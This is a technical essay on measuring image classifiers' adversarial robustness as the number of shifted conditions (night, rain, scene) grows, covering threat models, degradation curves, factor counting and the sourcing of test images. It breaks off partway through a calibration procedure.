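# Evaluating adversarial defences under distribution shift as the number of shifted factors grows

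## What is measured and why clean accuracy does not show it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle", "car" or "bus". Engineers train it by feeding labelled pictures to a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on pictures not used in training. The source of the training pictures and their labels is the training distribution, and the source of the test pictures is the test distribution. In an ordinary benchmark the two are the same, and the score is clean accuracy, the share of unattacked pictures from the training distribution that the classifier labels correctly.

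Clean accuracy does not measure how well a classifier handles images that someone has deliberately altered, or images taken under conditions absent from the training data. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, but both can occur in the same image when a classifier is in use.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, the altered picture is x′ = x + δ, and the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y. The definition needs a limit on δ, since otherwise the attacker could replace the object in the picture with a different one. The limit is ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,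 where p determines how the size of a change is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the picture by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. With p = 2, the size is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the attacker can concentrate the whole permitted change in a small patch.

The limit ε is part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues) sorts attacks on text classifiers into three groups by the attacker's knowledge, and the same names are used for images. A white-box attacker can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would alter the error. A grey-box attacker sees only the classifier's numerical scores for each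 label, and a black-box attacker sees only the final label.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the stated limit. Testers can only try the attacks they have, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Weak attacks had inflated results often enough that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public ranking using AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks.

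Most defences are of two kinds. In adversarial training, engineers attack the half-trained network at every step and adjust the weights so that it labels the attacked pictures correctly. In symbols, they look for weights θ that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where the loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. It works, at a price. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) covers 55 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adversarial training raised robustness to attack, but for a given network design there was a trade-off between that and robustness to natural changes in the pictures. Anyone who buys a defence for use outdoors should find this uncomfortable.

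Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the label. The best known, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share q of the votes, with q above one half, no change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(q) in the p = 2 norm can alter the label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the bound is about 0.64.

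Other certificates come from checking the network itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports such a check on 100 correctly classified images under shear, which slants the image. The check certified 76 images at a shear limit of 0.1 and only 4 at 0.2. Some of the other 96 may also be robust, because the procedure stopped after 20 minutes per image. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

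### Shift as a change in factors

Suppose a company trains its bicycle, car and bus classifier on photographs taken by day, in dry weather, on city streets, from the pavement. A customer photographs a bicycle at night. It is still a bicycle, but no training picture looks like this one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write distribution shift as

P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t),

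where X is the picture, Y the label, e_s the source of the training data and e_t the source of the test data. The night photograph is an example of a narrower case that they also define, in which P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not: the pictures differ, while the right answer for any given picture stays put.

The formula shows that two sources differ, but not how. Describing how they differ requires factors. A factor is a named property of the picture, such as time of day, that can vary without changing the correct label. Each of its values is a level ("day", "night"). A condition is one full combination of levels, and the training support is the set of conditions that occur in the training data. The company's training support contains a single condition: day, dry, city street, pavement.

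The letter k stands for the number of factors on which a test condition differs from the nearest condition in the training support. A bicycle at night has k = 1, a bicycle at night in the rain has k = 2, and a bicycle at night in the rain on a country lane has k = 3. Counting requires more care when the training data contain many combinations. All conditions with the same k form a shell. Severity is separate from k, so going from dusk to a moonless night makes one factor worse but leaves k at 1. The shear result also concerns severity.

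Conditions in the same shell need not be equally hard, or hard in the same way. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) tested many ImageNet classifiers, without attacking them, on shifts such as "in the grass", "studio lighting" and "red". Classifiers that were more accurate on unshifted images also tended to be more accurate on shifted ones, but the gain carried over least for lighting, more for attributes such as colour, and most for background.

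A classifier can be tested with or without an attack, and with or without a shift, which gives four quantities to measure. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured all four for hundreds of defended classifiers. The table shows their figures for one of the strongest, which Bai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| | Training conditions (k = 0) | Shifted conditions (k ≥ 1) |
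|---|---|---|
| No attack | Clean accuracy: 95.23% | Shifted accuracy: 79.09% |
| Attack within ε | Robust accuracy: 69.50% | Robust accuracy under shift: 43.32% |

Under the shift, this classifier loses about 17% of its accuracy without an attack and about 38% under attack. If the proportional loss were the same in both cases, robust accuracy under shift would be near 58%, but it is 43%. For this classifier, the loss measured without an attack therefore understates the loss under attack.

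The right-hand column is still a blunt instrument, because Li and colleagues averaged over four alternative test sets and fifteen kinds of image corruption at five severities each. They did not count factors, so one figure has to stand for everything beyond k = 0. A degradation curve spreads that figure out. It plots accuracy or robust accuracy against k, and if R(c) is robust accuracy in condition c and S_k is the shell at k, its simplest form is the plain average

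R(k) = (1/|S_k|) · Σ R(c), summed over all c in S_k.

There is already a case for reporting a curve rather than a single score as the severity of a shift varies. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that testing at only a few degrees of shift cannot distinguish two different patterns of decline, and that a model's lead at one degree may vanish when the same shift gets slightly stronger. Whether leads also vanish as the number of shifted factors grows needs to be tested separately.

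### An invented pair

The numbers below are invented. They describe two street-photograph classifiers, A and B, with equal clean accuracy.

| Invented figures | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no attack | 92% | 87% | 81% | 74% |
| B, no attack | 92% | 88% | 81% | 73% |
| A, attacked | 60% | 52% | 45% | 39% |
| B, attacked | 64% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

A and B tie on clean accuracy and score within about a point of each other on unattacked night and rain pictures. A buyer who consults a standard robustness ranking, which stops at k = 0, picks B. At k = 1, A leads by two points, but that lead is unreliable because, with 1,000 test pictures, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference becomes clear only at k = 2 and k = 3, by which point A withstands the attack on nearly three times as many pictures as B.

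Even without a shift, real classifiers with the same clean accuracy can differ in their accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues list one, built to resist corruptions, that scores 94.75% on clean inputs and 0.16% on attacked inputs.

### Why equal clean accuracy settles so little

In the daylight photographs, one network may rely on the outline of the wheels and another on the glint of sun on the frame. Both cues lead to the same answer in every picture in the training data and the clean test set, so the two networks get the same score. At night there is no glint of sun, so the second network loses the cue it relies on.

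D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Two runs of the same pipeline can therefore fail differently. By contrast, in the more familiar problem where the training data contain a misleading correlation that any top-scoring predictor has to exploit, retraining would reproduce the same defect.

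A simple illustration comes from a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally well. But infections later peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and 40% with the second. More data from the early weeks would do little to distinguish the two pairs. That requires data from later in the epidemic, when their predictions differ.

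D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Clean accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. They then tested all 50 copies on the same images, corrupted at the highest severity.

| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
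| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on clean ones, and a copy's clean score did not reliably predict its corrupted one. A larger model, pretrained on far more photographs, showed the same pattern. Across 30 versions, the standard deviation was 0.09 points on clean pictures and 1.9 points under changed contrast. These results are now old, and their scope is limited because each test changes only one property of the picture, at the benchmark's highest severity, and none includes an adversarial attack.

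The effect is mostly smaller in later measurements, but it does not disappear. Some of the spread between runs comes from chance, because the test set is finite, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, shows how to subtract that part. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The spread on sketches is more than seven times as large, but still small. Jordan does not explain the increase.

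In other benchmarks, variation hardly rose under shift. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, the average standard deviation was 2.6% under shift and 2.0% without, excluding two datasets with small test groups. This may be because WILDS supplies training data from several domains and a shifted validation set for choosing among models, which would rule out some of the bad candidates. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also found minimal variation between seeds. How much models with similar clean accuracy differ under shift therefore seems to depend on how varied the training data are and on the particular shift, so one would have to measure it case by case.

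Clean accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy under attack because an attacker does not choose shifts at random. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which two independent training runs have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but a small shift aimed at one triples its error and barely affects the other. The theoretical part of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also suggests that the close relation between clean and shifted accuracy can break down when an adversary who knows the models picks the direction of the shift.

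A "Rashomon set" is a family of models with similar accuracy that differ in their individual predictions (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*). Hsu and colleagues argue that an attack designed for one member may fail on the others, so a defender can switch models after a breach. Their evidence comes mainly from decision trees and linear models, with some small neural networks, and should not be assumed to hold for large image classifiers, where attacks often transfer between models.

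*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared image classifiers trained on variants of a dataset that kept the meaning of each picture. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was stable across the variants, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied. The models were retrained on each variant, so this is not a test-time shift. The result does show that robust accuracy can depend on features of the data that do not affect clean accuracy.

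The best evidence that accuracy without a shift predicts accuracy with one comes from comparing many models at once. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), clean accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shifts well, though adversarially trained models were among the exceptions. For classifiers under attack, Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between robust accuracy with and without a shift, for most of the shifts they tried. If that held at every k, a tester could rank defences by their robust accuracy at k = 0 without measuring the rest of the curve. But a line can fit hundreds of models, from poor to excellent, and still be little help in ranking two with similar scores, which is what a buyer has to do.

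We need to find out how fast reliability falls as k grows, and whether the fall distinguishes models that look alike at k = 0. These are separate questions. If every defence's reliability fell steeply and at the same rate, the curve would be a good reason not to use any of them on rainy nights, but it wouldn't help us choose between them.

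## Choosing the factors and counting how many have shifted

The horizontal axis of a degradation curve shows k, the number of changed factors, so a tester has to decide what counts as a factor before drawing the curve. A bicycle photographed at night under a street lamp has k = 1 if lighting is a single factor, but k = 2 if the tester splits lighting into time of day and light source. Values of k from studies with different factor lists are therefore not comparable. A tester who revises the list after seeing the results can also move awkward failures to higher values of k, which is a good reason to publish the list before testing.

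### What qualifies as a factor

A useful factor varies in deployment, leaves the correct label unchanged, and can take any of its levels regardless of the other factors' levels.

Without the deployment requirement, the list of factors would be endless. A classifier might fail on photographs turned upside down or tinted green without affecting any customer. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods for handling shift. No method was best everywhere, and results depended on which property of the picture changed, so they recommend evaluating methods in the context where people will use them. For the street-photograph company, that means checking how customers' pictures differ from the training set. Any factor the tester overlooks still varies. If the tester misses that customers use cheaper cameras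 than the company did, k will be 0 for all their dry daytime pictures, even though those pictures contain a shift.

Whether a factor leaves the label unchanged depends on the task. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) separates task-relevant factors, which have a causal relationship with the label, from task-irrelevant ones. In a drawing of a room where the label depends on an object's size, shape and hue, the hues of the floor and walls are task-irrelevant, and only these would count as factors here. The same property can be irrelevant to one task and relevant to another. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies, which are networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. One of their factors is whether the other road users are cars or animals. This is suitable for a policy that has to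 stay in its lane, but it would change the correct answer for a classifier with "car" among its labels. For the classifier, the factor would have to be restricted to objects in the background.

Independence is harder to achieve because real conditions occur together. In one of Mallak and Maalouf's comparisons, every winter drive takes place in snow and no other drive does. Moving from dry summer to winter therefore always adds two to k, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of snow from that of a winter landscape. A tester can separate them if a simulator can produce a dry winter road. If a combination cannot occur at all, the tester can exclude it or merge the two factors into one with levels such as "dry summer" and "snowy winter".

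### Counting from the nearest training condition

Write a condition as c = (c₁, …, c_M), with one level for each of M factors. The Hamming distance d(c, c′) between two conditions is the number of factors on which they differ. If T is the training support, then

k(c) = min over t in T of d(c, t).

Mallak and Maalouf define their shells in the same way.

Their five factors are scene (rural or urban), season (four levels), weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). That makes 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 conditions. Suppose the training data contain only one of them: rural, summer, dry, day, cars. A factor with m levels can match the training condition in one way and differ from it in m − 1 ways, so it contributes 1 + (m − 1)x, where x marks a difference. Multiplying the five terms gives

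(1 + x)³(1 + 3x)(1 + 2x) = 1 + 8x + 24x² + 34x³ + 23x⁴ + 6x⁵.

The coefficient of xᵏ is the size of shell k. For k = 1 it is eight, the sum of the alternatives for each factor: one scene, three seasons, two kinds of weather, one time of day and one kind of road user.

The plain average R(k) from the previous section gives more weight to factors for which the tester chose more levels. Three of those eight conditions are changes of season and only one is a change of time, so season has three times the weight of time at k = 1. Reporting each factor's result beside the average avoids this problem. Removing impossible conditions also changes the shell sizes. Without summer snow, there are 88 conditions, in shells of 1, 7, 21, 31, 22 and 6.

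Adding a second training condition leaves the test images unchanged, but many of them are now closer to the training data.

| Training support | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | Mean k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 1 | 8 | 24 | 34 | 23 | 6 | 2.92 |
| Two, differing only in time | 2 | 14 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 0 | 2.42 |
| Two, differing in all five factors | 2 | 16 | 48 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2.10 |

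In the middle row, the training data cover both day and night in otherwise identical conditions, so time can no longer add to k. The shell sizes are the coefficients of 2(1 + x)²(1 + 3x)(1 + 2x). In the bottom row, every test condition matches one training condition or the other on each of the three two-level factors, so it matches at least one of them on at least two factors, and k cannot exceed 3. Two very different training conditions bring the rest of the grid closer than two similar ones do, but whether accuracy also improves has to be tested.

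In Mallak and Maalouf's study, a dry summer night in town with cars has k = 2 for a policy trained only on dry rural summer days with cars. When they added rural nights to the training data, the same condition had k = 1. When models have different training data, k must therefore be recomputed for each model, or the models must be compared condition by condition. It is best to compute k with a program to avoid miscounts. For a policy with three training conditions, one of their tables lists an urban night with animals as having one changed factor, although it differs from the nearest training condition on two.

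Other fields use similar counts. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trains image generators on some combinations of factors and labels the rest level 1 or level 2, depending on whether they differ from the nearest training combination by one factor or two. *ConTSG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate time series, averages the Hamming distance to several nearby training examples instead of taking the minimum. Most models do worse on the farthest fifth of the test cases than on the closest fifth.

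An average is less sensitive than the minimum to stray training images. Under the minimum rule, a single rainy night photograph among a million daytime ones puts rainy nights in the training support and sets their k to 0. A tester can keep the minimum but count a condition as part of the support only if it appears in a set number of pictures or more. The tester should report that threshold with the results.

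### Three ways for one factor to shift

Wiles and colleagues tested classifiers on six image datasets without adversarial attacks. Their running example is dSprites, a set of computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts, which they coloured red, green or blue. The classifier has to name the shape, and colour is the factor that shifts. In the test data, each shape is equally likely to be any of the three colours. The training data differ from this in one of three ways.

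| Kind of shift | Training data | Methods that did best overall |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation with the label breaks | Each shape has its own colour, with a few exceptions | Learned augmentation |
| A level is rare | Only a few shapes are blue | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| A level is unseen | No shape is blue | Pretraining on ImageNet and standard augmentation |

Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training pictures, for example cropped or recoloured ones. In the learned version, a second network changes only a picture's colour, so the training data include blue squares as well as red ones. This undoes a correlation between shape and colour. Pretraining means first training the network on another large collection of pictures, here ImageNet. The advantage of pretraining under unseen levels came mainly from the synthetic datasets. Other methods did better on tissue images from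 unseen hospitals and wildlife photographs from unseen locations.

The outcome also depended on which property was the label. When Wiles and colleagues asked classifiers to name the colour of shapes absent from the training data, every method scored almost perfectly. Not all of them managed the reverse task, naming shapes in unseen colours. A result for "one unseen level" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level and the task.

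The count k, as defined so far, can miss two of the three kinds of shift. An unseen level always adds to k, but a rare level adds to it only if it falls below the tester's threshold. A broken correlation may add nothing, because the training support is defined without reference to labels. Suppose every training bicycle appears by day and every training bus at night. Night is in the training support, so a bicycle at night has k = 0, even though the training data contain no such image and the classifier may well label it a bus.

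Counting separately for each label fixes this. Let T_y be the set of conditions in which label y occurs in the training data, and let k be the distance from a picture of y to the nearest condition in T_y. The bicycle at night then has k = 1. Counting this way is particularly important for defended classifiers. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines the trade-off between adversarial training and robustness to shift for misleading correlations of this sort. A tester who looked only at unseen levels could miss that loss of robustness.

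Even when k is counted separately for each label, two conditions with the same k can pose different problems. Suppose the bicycles in the training data appear only on dry days and rainy nights. A bicycle on a rainy day and a bicycle on a snowy day both have k = 1. The rainy day is a new combination of rain and daylight, which both appear in the training data, whereas snow does not appear there at all. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) uses the word "compositional" only for problems like the rainy day, in which the training data contain every component of the test data.

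The new combination is often harder than one might expect. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 60–80% on unseen combinations for models that were perfect on the combinations they had trained on. The gap stayed large with four times as much training data of the same kind, but training on a greater variety of combinations helped. These classifiers were also tested without adversarial attacks.

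A tester can compare the two kinds fairly by holding the test images fixed and varying the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) does this with CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with their captions. Some versions are trained without any images from the test domain, or style of picture. Others are trained on images from that domain, but only of classes outside the test. All versions are tested on the same images, so differences in image difficulty cannot explain the results. Versions trained on more varied domains generalised better than those trained on natural images alone.

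*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) isolates a single change in a similar way. It uses the three kinds of shift from Wiles and colleagues and, when studying one kind at a time, gives all the other attributes a uniform distribution. Otherwise a test of rare colours might also be a test of rare sizes. For a degradation curve, this means labelling each shifted factor as unseen, rare or newly combined, and reporting separate results wherever a shell contains more than one kind of shift.

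### Severity and unequal steps

The Hamming distance ignores severity and also counts a change in any factor equally. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, changing from day to night reduced driving policies' success by about 31% on average, while changing from dry weather to rain reduced it by about 7%. A condition with k = 2 can therefore easily be milder than one with k = 1. Calibrating severity is part of making the test images, but no calibration will make every factor's effect equal for every model.

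An alternative is to drop the named factors and measure how far the test images lie from the training images. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, built such a test with an image generator, a program that turns a long list of random numbers into a picture. They drew the training images from one region of the generator's input space and the test images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. The intensity of a shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

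I = 1 − |training region ∩ test region| / |test region|.

If three quarters of the test region lies inside the training region, I = 0.25. Nobody knows the regions for real photographs, so Friedman and Chowers also use the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from each test image to its closest training image, averaged over the test set.

Friedman and Chowers made three kinds of shift: sliding the region sideways, enlarging it, and increasing the spread of the random numbers. For each, they generated small images resembling CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. The shifted images look much like the originals, yet accuracy fell steadily as the intensity rose, and the increased spread appeared to reduce it most. On the CIFAR-10 versions, the drop in accuracy was mostly a linear function of the nearest-neighbour distance. They call the gradient of this relationship the robustness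 slope. A slope of 0 means the shift does not reduce accuracy, and a steeply negative slope means accuracy falls quickly with distance.

The slope is a compact way to compare models. Training with augmentation made it flatter, though a drop of around 10% remained. Convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions suited to images, tended to have smaller drops than other designs. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference, but drawing them from the generator's whole input space eliminated the drop. These results are consistent with coverage mattering more than quantity, and they agree with the findings on unseen combinations.

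None of these classifiers was under attack, and the straight line may appear only for shifts made with a generator. A more basic limitation is that the distance does not identify what changed. A customer told that a classifier "fails at distance 14" has little to act on, unlike one told that it "fails at night". Friedman and Chowers also point out that two images can have very different pixel values and still show very similar objects, so a large distance does not necessarily make an image hard to classify.

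Still, the two measures work well together. Suppose the average distances in shells 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 18 and 20, and a model loses exactly 1.5 points of accuracy per unit of distance. Its losses are then 15, 27 and 30 points. Plotted against k, the curve flattens after the second factor because the third barely changes the pictures, not because the model has become more robust to further shifts. Readers could see this if the average distance were printed under each value of k.

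### When a "shifted" factor was in the training data all along

Augmentation widens the training support, which Friedman and Chowers suggest is one reason it flattened their slopes. It also makes shifted factors harder to count, because a factor may be absent from the photographs that the engineers collected but present in the altered copies that the network trained on.

Excluding the test's alterations from training does not solve the problem, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one type of augmentation each, none of which was blur, and tested them on blurred pictures. Shifting, slanting or rotating the training pictures cut the error substantially, but changing their colours did not help. Shifting, slanting and rotating helped because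 the procedure overlaid altered copies of a picture on one another, and several slightly displaced copies look like a blurred picture.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues run pictures through a reference network and record the average features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, after each alteration. If f(a) stands for the features after augmentation a, and f̄ for the average features after a given test corruption, the minimal sample distance is

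min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖.

The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is small if even one of the sampled augmentations comes close to the corruption. It was computed for 512 schemes, made from every subset of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes that came closer to a corruption generally had lower error on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, so distance may be a less reliable guide to error when lighting is one of the factors.

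They then built a new test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, the usual set of corrupted ImageNet pictures. They adjusted the severity of the new corruptions so that a network trained with only standard augmentation would perform about equally well on both tests.

| Augmentation in training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
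| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix, which blends several chains of alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, perform equally well on the usual test. On the new one, Patch Gaussian is only about a point better than standard training, while AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage. Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent deterioration, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder. None of these tests included an attack, but the warning probably applies to defences too, because adversarial training also adds altered pictures. A tester should be slow to count fine-grained noise as a new factor for a network that trained on it.

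Very little exposure may be enough. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark dots over a picture. Error on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. The number of examples may matter more than their share, which could explain why rare levels did harm in the work of Wiles and colleagues. Some of their runs included only ten pictures with the rare levels, whereas one per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures is 500, with fresh alterations on every pass.

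Pretraining on images from the web raises the same problem on a larger scale. Mallak and Maalouf count k from the driving data, but some of their policies use features from networks pretrained on large image collections, which may well have included city streets at night. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains copies or near-copies of the test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images of the same style, such as different drawings when the test consists of drawings. Removing duplicates from the training set takes out the copies but leaves the other images of the same style.

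Exposure to similar images in training does not fully explain CLIP's accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) removed images from LAION, a huge web collection, until its similarity to common test sets was no greater than ImageNet's, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. The pruning targeted similar images and may have left plenty of less similar ones in the same style, so the result is better evidence against near-copies as the main explanation than against exposure to a domain.

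How much a tester can check depends on access to the training data. Reading the list of augmentations takes little effort, and the minimal sample distance can reveal similarities that aren't obvious from the names. To check the images themselves, a tester can train a small classifier to recognise a level such as "night", run it over the whole training set and inspect the images it flags. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* uses this kind of classifier to separate natural images from drawings and other renditions.

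Random spot checks are not enough to show that a web-scale collection lacks a given kind of image. If a tester examines 3,000 pictures out of 400 million and finds no night scenes, the upper 95% confidence limit on their share is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the collection could still contain about 400,000 of them.

If the training data are secret, the tester can still report k relative to the declared training data, as long as they make this clear. Adding conditions to the training support can lower k but never raise it, so the declared k is an upper limit on the true one. The tester should also note for each factor whether exposure is excluded, confirmed or unknown. Where it is unknown, a flat curve might reflect either robustness to new conditions or earlier exposure to them, and the tester cannot tell which from the curve alone. A comparison is safer if both defences start from the same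 pretrained network and use the same further images and augmentations, because any hidden exposure is then common to both.

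## Getting correctly labelled images for each combination

After listing the factors, the tester needs pictures for every condition to be tested. The street-photograph company is unlikely to find many photographs of buses on country lanes on rainy nights. A tester can look for pictures that other people have already labelled, render new ones, use a program to alter daytime photographs, or generate pictures from a text description. Each picture has to show the labelled object and every change counted in k, and nothing else should have changed.

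| Source | Control over factors | Realism | Main cost | Characteristic fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn or staged sets (dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB) | Complete, for a few fixed factors | Low | Almost none | Scenes too simple to stand for customers' pictures |
| Annotated photographs (CelebA) | Only by selecting from what exists | High | Collecting and labelling | Missing combinations and unlisted changes |
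| Renderers and simulators | Exact | Varies | A 3D model of every object | Some materials and weather look wrong |
| Corruptions applied by program | Exact, for a few factors | Low | Almost none | Cannot move the camera or replace the scene |
| Generative models | Approximate | High | Computing time and checking | The object or the shift may be missing |

### Existing datasets and renderers

SmallNORB consists of photographs of toys in five categories, taken from 9 heights and 18 directions under 6 kinds of lighting. Each toy appears in all 972 combinations, and a tester can compute k for any picture from its file entry. Shapes3D also covers every combination of its factors, using drawings of a coloured object in a coloured room. These sets are useful for studying how shifts combine, but they can't show how well a classifier works in real-world conditions such as wet roads.

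CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, annotated with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing a hat". These allow about a trillion combinations, so nearly all combinations have no picture. The rare combinations that do occur may have only a handful of pictures.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found the same shortage in OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs of ten kinds of object. Of its 500 bad-weather pictures, they identified 273 with snow, 74 with rain and only 24 with fog. A ResNet-50 scored 62.5% on the fog pictures, but with so few pictures the standard error is about 10 points. On generated weather pictures, the same network's accuracy stayed around 95% until the weather became fairly severe. The real photographs also differ from the training set in quality, size and how much of the object is visible, and Dünkel and colleagues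 suspect that these differences account for part of the loss in accuracy.

A renderer avoids both problems because the operator places the object, the lamp and the camera, and can change one at a time. It is also the natural choice when viewpoint is a factor. However, someone has to supply a 3D model of each object, and *Dataset Interfaces* adds that rendered pictures are often not photorealistic. Snow is particularly hard to render. The modelling is manageable for a company with three classes, but probably not for a classifier with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

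### Corruptions, one at a time and then two

ImageNet-C set the pattern for altering photographs with software. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each, producing 75 versions of the validation set. Each altered image keeps its original label, so nobody has to annotate it.

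Some corruptions do more damage than others at the same nominal severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), with both sums over s = 1 to 5.

This makes the scores easier to compare, but the images are still unequally degraded. Fog at severity 3 can hide much more of an object than a brightness change at severity 3. ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions one at a time, so it tests a network trained on uncorrupted photographs only up to k = 1.

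Continuously Changing Corruptions applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each picture in succession, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test networks that keep adapting to unlabelled pictures while in use, and *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) still uses it for that purpose.

Press and colleagues measured how hard each mixture was by applying it to 5,000 validation pictures and recording the accuracy of a ResNet-50. With 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of severities, this took about 463 million classifications. The results form a grid for each pair. Along two edges, one corruption has severity 0 and the picture has only the other, while the interior holds the true mixtures.

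The benchmark then follows a path through each grid that keeps the ResNet-50's accuracy close to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%. At each step, the first corruption gets 0.25 weaker or the second gets 0.25 stronger. Constant difficulty suits a study of adaptation, because a drop in accuracy then points to the adaptation method. But it would ruin a degradation curve, because if the tester weakened each corruption whenever they added another, the reference network's curve would be flat by construction.

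### Making single steps comparable before stacking them

For a degradation curve, the tester can reuse the calibration but should apply it only to single factors, setting the severities so that each factor alone reduces a reference network's accuracy by about the same amount. The severities then stay fixed when factors are combined.

1. Choose several reference networks of different designs, none of which is among the defences under test. Check their augmentations for anything that resembles the factors.
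2. Set a target loss that leaves room for the whole stack. If the networks start at 76% and each factor removes a tenth of the remaining accuracy, four factors leave about 50%. If each removes half, four leave under 5%, and differences between defences disappear near zero.
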